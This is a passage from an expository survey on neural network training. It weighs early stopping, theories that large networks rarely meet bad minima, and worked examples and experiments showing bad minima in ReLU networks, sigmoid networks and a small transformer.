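A gradient above zero is therefore no reason to reject a run that was stopped on the basis of validation, but the run isn't acceptable just because its gradient is small, since the weights may still have most of the distance left to move along a direction that is important but slow to learn.

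The argument is weaker when there may be bad minima. Least squares has none, so we can't use the calculations above to estimate how much worse a bad minimum would be. A validation rule also compares a checkpoint only with others from the same run. Take runs A and B from the earlier example, which both had a validation error of 8 percent when the engineer stopped them. If A's error would have fallen to 5 percent with more training while B's stayed at 8, the difference would matter to someone who cared only about new data. Low validation error can show that a run is good enough for its purpose, but not that the same network would have done little better from another start or with more training.

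### The economic argument

Time spent on approaching the minimum is also time that the engineer could have spent on something else. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, built a theory around this cost. They take the error of the best possible predictor as the baseline and split the excess above it into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

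Approximation error arises because the chosen family of models may not contain the best predictor. Estimation error arises because the training loss is computed on a finite sample, so its minimizer is not the best model in the family. Optimization error is the further change in error on new data caused by stopping training short of that minimizer.

In what they call small-scale learning, the number of examples is the limit, and there is time to make the optimization error negligible, so one might as well do it. In large-scale learning, the limit is computing time, and a less exact solution can free time for more examples. Suppose a model has an estimation error of 0.010 and an optimization error of 0.002 after training on a million examples. Training to the minimum would reduce the total error by 0.002. If estimation error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, using the same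 time to train on a second million would reduce the total by up to 0.005.

This trade-off favours SGD, even though it is poor at finding the exact minimum. To get ten times closer to the minimum, measured by training loss, SGD needs about ten times as many steps, whereas exact gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra steps. But each exact step requires a pass through all the examples. Bottou and Bousquet calculated the time needed to reduce the excess error on new data to a given level, and found that SGD was faster for large problems. In the worst case they considered for exact gradient descent, it needs roughly 100 times as long to cut the excess error tenfold, while SGD needs ten times as long.

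The optimization error can be negative. If the true position is 1 in both directions of the least-squares example, the excess squared error on new inputs is 0.020 at the minimum and 0.015 at step 138. The optimization error at step 138 is therefore −0.005, and continuing to train to the minimum would make the predictions worse.

Bottou and Bousquet assume a convex training loss with a single minimum, so more steps can always bring the loss closer to that minimum, and the engineer only has to decide whether the reduction is worth the extra time. A network in a bad minimum also has a training loss above the lowest possible value, but more steps of the same kind may do nothing to reduce it. To judge whether stopping was worthwhile, the engineer needs some idea of how large the optimization error is and whether further training would reduce it, and a stopped run doesn't directly show either.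 Having a better use for the time justifies ending a run, but it does not show that the network had no serious optimization problem.

### When fitting every label is best

The strongest form of the first view holds that when labels are noisy, it is best to stop training before the network fits all of them. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (October 2026), Boncoraglio and Zdeborová showed that this is false for some kernel models and worked out exactly where it fails.

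In their model, a fraction q of the training labels are coin flips, and the rest follow a linear rule that assigns each input to one of two classes. The inputs are high-dimensional, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension. A kernel model trains by gradient flow without a penalty until it fits every label, including the random ones. They then ask when during training its error on the linear rule was lowest.

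The answer depends on two parts of the kernel. The linear part, of strength A, lets the model learn the rule. The higher-order part, of strength M, is almost zero between any two different inputs but not between an input and itself, so it lets the model fit a single label with hardly any effect on its predictions elsewhere. Once training has converged, the model's predictions on new inputs cover a fraction s/(s + p) of each direction, where s is the curvature of the linear part and p is the ratio M/A. This is the formula for ridge regression with penalty p, so the kernel has a built-in penalty. Stopping early only shrinks the predictions further.

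Whether that extra shrinkage helps depends on whether p is below the critical value:

p_c = π / [2(1 − q)²] − 1

This is about 0.94 when 10 percent of the labels are random, 1.45 when 20 percent are, and 5.3 when half are. The result divides the kernels into three groups:

- If p is below p_c, the built-in penalty is too weak. The test error eventually rises, and stopping at a finite time is best.
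- If p is above p_c, the test error falls all the way to interpolation, so stopping early does harm. The final error is still higher than a better kernel would give.
- If p equals p_c, the interpolating solution has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

The number of examples per dimension does not move the boundary, but it does change how much stopping matters. For one kernel, whose boundary lies at 26 percent random labels, the contours on the map of gains from stopping range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Even where stopping helps, it cannot quite match the best interpolating kernel. Ridge regression can match that kernel because its added penalty exactly makes up the difference between p and p_c.

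The theory keeps the kernel fixed, whereas a neural network changes its features as it trains. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore also trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,400 of them cars with random labels. Two-layer networks, and models that trained only their last layer, became worse at recognizing new cats and dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label, and that error hardly rose afterwards.

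The pattern held when they changed the loss, added image augmentation and varied the share of random labels. But when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, some of the deeper networks trained with squared error became visibly worse late in training. The theory also does not explain how a deep network would arrive at features that behave like the critical kernel.

Low error on new data is still the goal, but these results limit when stopping before the training minimum helps to reach it. When p is below p_c, an engineer can lower test error by stopping before the minimum. When p is at or above p_c, low test error requires low training loss, so an obstacle on the way to the minimum can also reduce accuracy on new data. Even the networks that had fitted every random label had not converged. In the runs with squared error, the training loss was generally still falling after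 1,500 epochs.

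## The view that large networks seldom meet bad minima

A bad minimum would matter even to an engineer who cares only about performance on new data if low test error sometimes requires low training loss. People who hold the second view think large networks rarely reach such a minimum. If they are right, stopping a run early would seldom hide a bad minimum, because enough further training would usually have brought the loss close to the lowest the network could reach.

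The view began with experience in training networks. Around 1990, most researchers worked with small networks, which often trained unreliably. Researchers who later trained larger networks with SGD got very similar performance from different random starts, as Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) recount in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*. Theorists tried to explain this similarity with simplified networks whose critical points they could classify or count.

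### Linear networks

The simplest of these networks have linear units, which only add up their weighted inputs. With two layers of one weight each, the output is w₁w₂x. If the network has to output 1 for the input 1, the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². It is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and the only other critical point is w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is 1. Raising both weights from there lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it, so the point is a saddle.

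Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that linear networks with one hidden layer have no bad minima under squared error. They assumed that the data vary in every direction and that certain eigenvalues computed from the data are distinct. Real data usually satisfy these assumptions.

Suppose such a network must reproduce four uncorrelated inputs, with variances 8, 4, 2 and 1, using only two hidden units. It can preserve two of the inputs, and its average squared error is the total variance of the other two. The error is lowest, at 3, when the network preserves the inputs with variances 8 and 4. Preserving those with variances 8 and 2 gives another critical point, with an error of 5. Gradually replacing the input of variance 2 with the one of variance 4 lowers the error steadily from 5 to 3. The second point is therefore a saddle, and so is every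 other critical point above the minimum.

Baldi adds in *Linear Learning* that saddles with lower error are harder to escape because fewer directions reduce the error. In the example, four such swaps lower the error from the critical point that preserves variances 2 and 1, but only one does from the point that preserves 8 and 2.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that linear networks of any depth and width have no bad minima, under similar conditions on the data. With two or more hidden layers, however, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddles. For example, the loss (1 − w₁w₂w₃)² has a saddle where all three weights are zero, and every entry of the Hessian is zero there. Raising each weight to 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to only 0.998, compared with 0.980 in the two-weight network.

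A linear network can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has. These theorems therefore show that stacking layers doesn't by itself create bad minima, but they leave open whether nonlinear units do. The bad minimum that Świrszcz and colleagues constructed depends on a hidden unit that is off for some inputs, which a linear unit never is.

Kawaguchi extended the result to networks of ReLUs, units that output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. He assumed that every path from an input to an output is active with the same probability, regardless of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over the active paths then turns the network into a linear one. The assumption removes the behavior that makes bad minima possible in ReLU networks.

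### Random landscapes

Another argument is based on the number of weights, N. A critical point is an ordinary local minimum only if the loss has positive curvature in every direction, which means that all N eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. If each eigenvalue were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the probability of this would be 2^(−N), or about 1 in 1,000 for ten weights and 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

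Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, drew on a calculation by the physicists Bray and Dean that accounts for the dependence between a Hessian's eigenvalues. In random Gaussian functions of many variables, the share of negative eigenvalues at a critical point almost always rises with the point's height. High critical points in these functions are therefore saddles with many downward directions, and nearly all local minima are close in height to the global minimum.

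A network's loss depends on its data and architecture, so it need not resemble a typical random function. Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which can approach saddles as well as minima. As predicted, more of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative at the points they found with higher error.

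Some of those points may not have been critical, though. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that the search methods in this line of work often end in places where the gradient is not zero but its length stops changing, as on a straight slope.

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the resemblance to random functions instead of assuming it. They wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it, or nothing if a unit on the path is off. They then made several assumptions:

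- Each path has its own independent, normally distributed input, although in a real network one input feeds many paths.
- Each path is active with the same probability, regardless of the input.
- A small set of distinct weights could replace the full set with little loss of accuracy, and these weights are spread evenly over the network.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

Under these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physics model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already counted the critical points of that energy. As the network grows, the critical points with few negative eigenvalues concentrate in a narrow band above the global minimum, and the number of local minima above the band shrinks exponentially. If the average loss is set to zero, the band for a network with three layers of weights runs from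 about −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, where Λ grows with the size of the network. A minimum at the top of the band is therefore about 98.5 percent as far below the average as the global minimum is.

Choromanska and colleagues concede that their assumptions may be unrealistic. Kawaguchi points out, more specifically, that the correct outputs no longer appear in the final formula. Its value is therefore the same whatever the network is supposed to learn, whether the task is easy or impossible.

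They also trained 1,000 networks on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with one hidden layer of between 25 and 500 units. Test loss varied less between runs in larger networks, as the model predicts. In the networks small enough to check, at most about 1 percent of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative at the end of training. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, which also gives some support to the first view.

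All these runs stopped after 200 epochs. The narrow spread in their results makes it unlikely that a few unlucky starts led to much worse results than the rest. But runs can end with similar losses that are all well above the lowest possible loss, and comparing the runs with one another would not reveal this.

### Very wide networks

With enough units, one can rule out many bad minima without assuming randomness. Suppose the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. Let Φ be a table with one row per example that lists the outputs of these units, and let r be the list of the network's errors. Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the final layer's weights is proportional to:

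Φᵀr

If the rows of Φ are linearly independent, this product is zero only when every error is zero. Any critical point where the rows are linearly independent therefore fits all the training examples exactly.

The condition can fail, for instance when many units are inactive on every training example, and bad minima may exist at such points. Theorists have therefore often proved a weaker property, the absence of bad valleys, which means that from any point above the lowest loss, some continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. The path may begin with a flat stretch, where gradient descent has no slope to follow.

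Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, note that even this weaker property has required extreme overparameterization, meaning far more weights than the task needs. The argument above would require 50,000 units in one layer for CIFAR-10. For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, it would require a layer far wider than any developers build.

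### The straight-line experiment

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, looked for obstacles in networks that people actually used. They took a network's starting weights w₀ and its final weights w₁, and plotted the loss at evenly spaced points on the straight line between them:

w(α) = (1 − α) · w₀ + α · w₁, for α from 0 to 1

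They did this for seven models, including several fully connected networks for MNIST, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) trained on text. In most cases the loss fell smoothly along the whole line, in a roughly bowl-shaped curve. They sampled 200 points on the line, then 200 more near each end, and found no small bumps.

The convolutional network had a low barrier near its starting weights. A generative model had a high local minimum on the straight line, but SGD went around it. SGD did not follow the line in the other models either, and in one MNIST network a low, steep wall kept it in a narrow canyon away from the line. Still, Goodfellow and colleagues found no sign that local minima or saddles had slowed SGD. They thought the main difficulties were gradient noise and poor conditioning, meaning that curvature differs greatly between directions.

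However, they usually chose the final weights by early stopping. The line ends where the run stopped, so the plot can't show an obstacle that the run would have met later. Even if the run had converged, a smooth line would not rule out a bad minimum. On the one-weight curve with two valleys, the line from the left-hand slope to the floor of the shallow valley goes down all the way but ends in a bad minimum.

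The final loss is better evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Goodfellow and Vinyals (2014) plotted a ReLU network for MNIST whose training loss fell from about 2.30 to about 0.002. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.30, and the loss cannot go below zero. So even if this run stopped early, it cannot have been heading for a bad minimum in any important sense. The same reasoning does not work for the LSTM, whose loss ended far above zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so nobody knows how low its loss could have gone.

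Early stopping therefore weakens the inference only slightly when the training loss is already close to zero, but greatly when it is not. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that they chose models known to perform well, which leaves out the networks most likely to have got stuck.

Their bowl-shaped curves did not carry over to larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment using test loss and found a similar curve only on MNIST. In two deeper networks for CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its starting value along most of the line. In a network for ImageNet, the loss did not drop before the final point. Frankle also drew lines to the final weights from points later in training. In the CIFAR-10 networks, barriers appeared on lines that started only about 16 steps into the 62,560-step run, then disappeared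 on lines that started later in training.

These barriers are weak evidence of obstacles, just as a smooth line is weak evidence that there are none. In the two-weight network, a curve of zero-loss points connects (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but the loss at the midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.32.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the network is built. In a ReLU network with 16 layers and no biases (the constants that units add to their sums), multiplying every weight by 0.8 multiplies the output by 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.03. So on a line that starts near zero, the output stays small until close to the end. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) proves for a simplified model that the biases dominate early on the line, so the loss stays flat before it falls.

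Lucas, Bae and Zhang (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that the loss usually decreases steadily along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained weights, but that they could reliably break this pattern by encouraging the weights to move far from their starting values. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a steady decrease in all 60 trials with small networks trained to solve physics equations. The pattern is common, but we can infer little from it about whether bad minima exist elsewhere.

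### No bad minima, but targets that are hard to learn

Even if a network provably has no bad minima, training may not succeed in a reasonable time. Furman and colleagues show this with tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs up a tree. Each node combines the results from below by a rule that is linear in each of them separately, as xy is linear in x and in y. The network's weights are the numbers that define these rules. A node can act as a logic gate such as AND, so the network can compute any logical formula that uses each input at most once.

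A theorem whose proof was checked with the proof assistant Lean shows that every local minimum with minimum norm is a global minimum. Minimum norm means that no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the target exactly and that the loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, not just a training sample.

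The minimum-norm condition is necessary, since they also constructed a bad minimum whose squared weights sum to 14, although weights whose squares sum to 8 would compute the same function. But the condition is plausible, because gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point stays at such points, and weight decay pushes other runs towards them. Even without the condition, these networks have no bad valleys.

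Yet the same networks can represent targets that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. One example is the parity of an unknown subset of n input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit in the subset flips the answer, so a prediction that ignores even one of them is right only half the time. A partly correct subset therefore gives the search no guidance, and with 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets. A theorem by Kearns implies that gradient descent cannot learn every such parity in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. The theorem covers gradients averaged over all inputs and known only to limited precision, and later work extends such results to SGD with moderately large batches.

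If bad minima don't cause the difficulty, Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles do. They work out an example for the parity of all n inputs, where n is a power of two. Their tree has n/2 nodes at the bottom, each taking two inputs. When every weight is ½, the network gives both answers the same score whatever the input, and its loss is 1/8, although a loss of zero is possible.

This point is a saddle. As long as one bottom node keeps all its weights at ½, the output doesn't depend on that node's two inputs and so is no better than chance. The top node must also change before the output can favor the correct answer. Progress therefore requires small changes in n/2 + 1 nodes at once, and the gain is proportional to the product of those changes. Within a small distance d of the saddle, the loss can fall by at most:

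C · d^(n/2 + 1)

C is a constant that may depend on n. Suppose that along the best path the loss has fallen by s^k/k at distance s, with k = n/2 + 1. Gradient flow then moves at speed s^(k−1), and the table shows how long it takes to get from s = 0.1 to s = 1.

| Inputs | k | Fall in loss at s = 0.1 | Time to reach s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 333 |
| 16 | 9 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 million |
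| 32 | 17 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 67 trillion |

At an ordinary saddle with a negative eigenvalue of −1, covering the same distance takes 2.3 units of time. The true saddle may be even flatter than the one used in the table, because Furman and colleagues proved only a lower limit on its flatness.

They did not prove that such saddles are the reason parities are hard to learn. Kearns's theorem is about the whole class of parities, while the calculation describes one point for one parity, and a training run may never pass near that point. Gradient noise might also speed up the escape from the saddle. There is also little reason to think that recognizing photographs resembles learning a parity, since partial progress on photographs usually lowers the loss. The example does show that a network can have no minimum-norm bad minima and still have places where gradient descent makes almost no progress.

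### What the shape of the loss implies for a finite run

A proof that there are no bad minima is useful because bad minima can trap even noisy training. Furman and colleagues cite a standard approximation in which the time to escape from a minimum grows as e^(Δ/ε), where Δ is the height of the lowest barrier and ε is the strength of the noise. This factor is about 22,000 when the barrier is 10 times the noise and about 500 million when it is 20 times the noise. Without such barriers, a run does not need an unlikely series of uphill steps to escape.

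But the proof sets no limit on how long the run will take. In the idealized example with 32 inputs, leaving the saddle takes longer, ignoring constant factors, than escaping a true minimum with a barrier 20 times the noise. An engineer whose run was near that saddle would see a flat loss curve and a tiny gradient, and a stopping rule with a patience of 20 epochs would end the run.

Run B from the earlier example would have levelled off at a training loss of 0.25. If a theorem showed that its network had no bad minima and could reach zero loss, the engineer would know that 0.25 was not the loss of a minimum. The run might be crossing a plateau, or its learning rate might have become too small. More training could help in principle, but the theorem would not show whether it would take another ten epochs or too many to be practical.

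No such theorem covers most practical networks, because they are nonlinear and usually much narrower than the proofs require. The best support for the second view is therefore that many large networks have reached very low training loss. This evidence is strong for tasks where the lowest possible loss is known to be near zero. It is much weaker for runs that stop at a higher loss, where the question of bad minima matters most.

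## The view that bad minima exist and stopped runs can miss them

A run that brings the training loss close to zero cannot have ended in a bad minimum, but many runs stop at a higher loss. On the third view, some of those runs may have been heading for a bad minimum, because such minima exist in many kinds of network and training can reach them. The evidence ranges from examples one can check by hand to networks trained on real photographs.

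### How one hidden unit gets trapped

In the five-point example of Świrszcz and colleagues from the introduction, the network's output is v · max(0, wx + b) + c. At the bad minimum, where w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, the loss is 18 and the hidden unit is off at x = 1 and x = −1. As long as it stays off there, the loss is:

(squared errors at 5, 4 and 3) + (c + 3)² + (c − 3)² = (squared errors at 5, 4 and 3) + 18 + 2c²

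This can never be less than 18. The value of wx + b is −2 at x = 1 and −4 at x = −1, so a small change to w and b cannot switch the unit on at either input.

In the better setting, with w = −7 and b = −4, the unit is on only at x = −1, where it correctly outputs 3. The network outputs 0 at the other four inputs, whose targets are 2, 1, 0 and −3, so the loss is 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14. On the straight line between the two settings, the loss rises to 23 and stays there for about half the distance, because the unit is off at all five inputs. Gradient descent started there could change only c. It would raise c to 0.6, the average target, and end at a loss of 21.2, another bad minimum.

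Świrszcz and colleagues proved that almost every regression task has bad minima in which all the units in one layer are off for every training example. Small changes to the weights leave those units off, and the later layers can do no better than output the average target. Better weights exist if the first layer has at least three units, since three ReLUs can form a narrow bump that corrects the output at a single input. The bad settings fill a region of weight space, so random starting weights can land there.

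Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020), in *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*, estimated how likely that is. It can happen when all the weights and biases of a layer after the first start out negative. With two units per layer, each such layer has six weights and biases. If each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that all six are negative is 1/64 per layer, or 79 percent for at least one layer in 100. With ten units per layer, there are 110 weights and biases, and the probability per layer drops to about 1 in 10³³. The risk is therefore mainly to networks that are much deeper than they are wide, and trying several random starts reduces it.

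An earlier version of the paper by Świrszcz and colleagues reports a similar failure on real data. They trained networks on MNIST after shifting the average of the random starting weights, so that many units began switched off for most or all of the images. Networks with badly chosen starting weights still had not found a good solution after 1,000,000 updates, and adding layers did not help. Stopping these runs early would have missed nothing. However, standard methods, unlike this experiment, draw starting weights with an average of zero.

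### Bad minima without inactive units

A network can also divide its units badly between different parts of the data. Another example from Świrszcz and colleagues has three points near x = 0, three near x = 11, and a network with three hidden units. Two units can fit either group exactly, which leaves one unit to fit a straight line to the other group. The group near 0 bends more sharply, so a straight line fits it worse. The squared errors sum to 0.17 when that group has two units and to 0.67 when it has one, and both arrangements are local minima. To move a unit from one group to the other, training would have to slide the bend in that unit's output across the gap, which raises the error along the way.

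These examples use ReLUs, which have a sharp corner. Świrszcz and colleagues also found a bad minimum with sigmoid units, which respond smoothly and never switch off completely. Their example has ten data points and nine weights. The loss at the minimum is 0.578, although other weights give a loss of 0.382. All nine eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, so the loss curves upwards in every direction.

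To see how often random starts fail, they trained small networks on XOR and on a flattened version of it with two corners moved inwards. XOR has four points at the corners of a square, and opposite corners belong to the same class. The table shows how often training on all four points at once solved the task. Adam is an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Hidden units | XOR, ReLU, gradient descent | Flattened, ReLU, gradient descent | Flattened, ReLU, Adam | Flattened, sigmoid, gradient descent | Flattened, sigmoid, Adam |
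|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 47% | 33% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 68% | 51% | 100% | 27% |
| 7 | 89% | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

Extra units help, as the second view predicts, but gradient descent still failed on the flattened task in 14 percent of runs with seven ReLUs. Some failures in the table may not be due to bad minima. With three sigmoid units, gradient descent always succeeded and Adam never did, although both were minimizing the same loss. Adam's settings or the length of its runs may explain the difference. Świrszcz and colleagues also note that SGD could solve XOR with only two hidden units, so gradient noise may help.

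### Minima inherited from linear models

A ReLU network can get stuck at a bad minimum when all its units are on for every training example. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, considered networks with biases large enough to keep every unit on. Since max(0, z) is z when z is positive, such a network computes a linear function of the training inputs, and it still does after any small change to the weights. If the network matches the best linear model, no small change can reduce the training loss. Deep networks have bad minima of this kind on almost every standard benchmark, because they fit the data better than linear models do.

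Goldblum and colleagues tested for bad minima on CIFAR-10. From the default random starting weights, a fully connected network reached a training loss of 0.006. When they started it from weights that copied a linear classifier, the loss fell only from 1.5702 to 1.5699. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue they estimated there was positive, which is consistent with a local minimum.

Training also failed from large biases that did not copy any classifier. Raising the biases by 20 gave a final loss of 2.330, and drawing them at random between −50 and 50 gave 2.315. Both losses are higher than the 2.303 that results from giving all ten classes equal probability, so these networks had learned nothing. The loss is convex in the weights of the last layer, so at an exact critical point it cannot be higher than the loss of the best constant prediction, which is at most 2.303. Unless the reported losses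 include a penalty on the weights, both runs therefore stopped before reaching a minimum or any other critical point, even though their gradients had lengths of only 0.009 and 0.005.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that bad minima are more common than people had believed, and that training avoids them because researchers have refined starting weights and optimizers over many years. The bad minima they found were very sharp. At the one copied from the linear classifier, the largest curvature was about 113,600, compared with 24 after ordinary training. Training tends to reach very sharp minima from only a small volume of weight space, so a random start is unlikely to lead to one.

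### Almost certain to miss the global minimum

Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, proved that for some networks, the probability that training misses the global minimum of the loss approaches 1 as the number of hidden units grows. These networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs and are trained with SGD, Adam or a similar method. The loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, and the proof assumes that the network cannot represent the target exactly.

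The proof relies on units that are inactive for every possible input at initialization. Such a unit gets no gradient, so it stays inactive. At the global minimum every unit is active, because another active unit could always reduce the loss. A single inactive unit therefore keeps the network from reaching the global minimum.

Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, and its starting weights and biases follow the same normal distribution around zero. Each unit is then inactive with probability 3/8, so a network with 20 units has an average of 12.5 active units and a 99.99 percent chance of at least one inactive unit. A network with an inactive unit can't reach the lowest loss possible with 20 units, but it may come close. Jentzen and Riekert state that their theorem does not show that training fails, because the minima that SGD finds may be almost as good as the global one.

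The theorem also has little practical relevance when there are many inputs. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, the probability that a given unit starts inactive is below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ in the same set-up, so nobody could build a network wide enough to make an inactive unit likely. A unit can much more easily be inactive for all real photographs, which cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, but the theorem assumes that every combination of inputs can occur. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) extends the result to deep ReLU networks and more optimizers.

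### A small transformer with ordinary starting weights

In *Local to Global*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) found a bad minimum that training reaches from standard starting weights. They studied a transformer with only one layer. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The data were sequences of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. A 1 follows a 0 with probability p, and a 0 follows a 1 with probability q.

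In one experiment, p was 0.5 and q was 0.8. A network that uses the previous symbol can reach a loss of 0.619. If it ignores that symbol and always gives a 1 a probability of 38 percent, the overall frequency of 1s, its loss is 0.666. The transformer ended at the higher loss when it started from small random weights, but reached the lower one when it started from weights that Makkuva and colleagues chose using their theory.

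They explain the failure with a version that has two weights, e and w, and a bias. The higher the network's score for a 1, the more probable it considers a 1. If the previous symbol is a 1 instead of a 0, the score changes by:

e² · (1 + 2w|w|)

When p + q is greater than 1, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0, so this number should be negative. Its best value in the experiment is −1.39. But e² is never negative, and the expression in brackets is close to 1 when w starts near zero, so the previous symbol shifts the prediction in the wrong direction. Gradient descent reduces the resulting error by shrinking e to zero, after which changing w has no effect. The number can become negative only if w falls below −0.71, but the gradient hardly moves w while it is near zero.

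The weight e appears squared because the transformer uses the same numbers to represent a symbol as input and to score it as output, a common way to reduce the number of weights. If p + q is less than 1, the best value is positive, and training from small random weights leads to the global minimum.

An engineer who did not know how the sequences were produced would see the loss level off at 0.666 and might conclude that the sequences were hard to predict. The engineer could discover the mistake by retraining from different starting weights, but not by training for longer.

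### A bad minimum that improves predictions

The network from the introduction that got stuck at a training loss of about 0.082 comes from *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, by Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion. It had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLUs and learned a linear rule with five inputs. It had enough units to fit all 8,000 noisy labels exactly, so its loss was far above the lowest it could reach.

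Boursier and Flammarion trained such networks on data sets of different sizes, for 8 million steps each. The networks interpolated small data sets, but with more than roughly 3,000 examples they did not, and their predictions were close to those of ordinary least squares.

The first phase of training explains this result. The starting weights were very small, and small hidden units change direction quickly but grow slowly. Each unit turns in a direction that depends on the average of label times input over the examples that activate it. When there are few examples, noise makes these averages differ, and the units end up pointing in many directions. The noise averages out as examples are added, until almost all the units turn along the true rule or directly against it. Units that point the same way are active on the same examples and get gradients in the same direction, so they stay aligned.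 The 10,000 units then behave much like two units, which cannot fit the noise in 8,000 labels.

The directions of the units at the end of training fit this account. With 5,000 examples, 91 percent of the units were closely aligned with the least-squares solution, compared with 31 percent with 500 examples. Boursier and Flammarion also proved, under stricter assumptions, that the effect occurs at any width once the number of examples exceeds a constant times d³ log d, where d is the number of inputs.

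The learning rate might also have been too high for the network to settle at a lower loss. To check this, they continued training from the final weights for 4 million steps, multiplying the learning rate by 0.85 every 50,000 steps. The loss fell only to just above 0.0815, so the learning rate was not what had kept it high.

The check is weaker evidence about whether much longer training would have helped. The learning rates summed over all steps of the continuation came to only about 4 percent of the total for the original run, so the weights had little chance to move far. The length of the original run, about 32,000 epochs, is better evidence that the network was stuck, and the theorem gives a reason to expect this. A fresh run with a learning rate ten times lower also ended near the least-squares solution.

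Getting stuck improved the networks' predictions. The networks that interpolated 500 examples had a much higher test loss than least squares on the same data. Above the threshold, the test loss was close to the noise level. The first and third views are both right here, because the minimum had a high training loss but predicted new data well.

Stopping early would hide the difference between the two outcomes, as with runs A and B in the introduction. The network learns the linear rule before it fits any noise, whether it has 500 examples or 8,000, so the training losses could be similar if an engineer stopped both runs just after the network learned the rule.

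### Are these cases too artificial?

None of these cases combines real data, ordinary starting weights and a large network, so someone who holds the second view can reply that they don't resemble ordinary training. Świrszcz and colleagues chose the data or the starting weights. Goldblum and colleagues used real photographs but unusual biases. Makkuva and colleagues used standard starting weights, but their data had only two symbols. Boursier and Flammarion trained a very wide network, but with five inputs and unusually small starting weights.

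Some recent results support this reply. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) trained networks from 10,000 random starts to imitate another network. When both networks had 17 hidden units, training often got stuck at one of a few distinct loss levels. When the trained network had two extra units, most runs ended near zero loss. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) studies phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs. Bad minima were likely to exist in this problem, but simple methods did not often get trapped in them.

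Adding units does not always solve the problem. Boursier and Bowditch (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, studied networks with one hidden layer and weight decay. They showed that bad minima become a negligible share of all minima once the width reaches roughly n^d or 2^n, whichever is smaller, for n examples with d inputs. For 100 examples with five inputs, that is 10 billion units. Even then, training from small starting weights can end in a bad minimum. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) rules out bad minima except in a set of weights with zero volume, but notes that gradient descent may still approach that set.

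*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) describes bad minima that exist at any width and attract training from a region with positive volume, though that volume may be small. In its example, all the output weights are negative, which happens in only about one in a million random starts with 20 units.

### Evidence from language models

The best test would be to train large networks many times in the ordinary way. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this for language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was very consistent between runs of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and the training loss had spiked in both.

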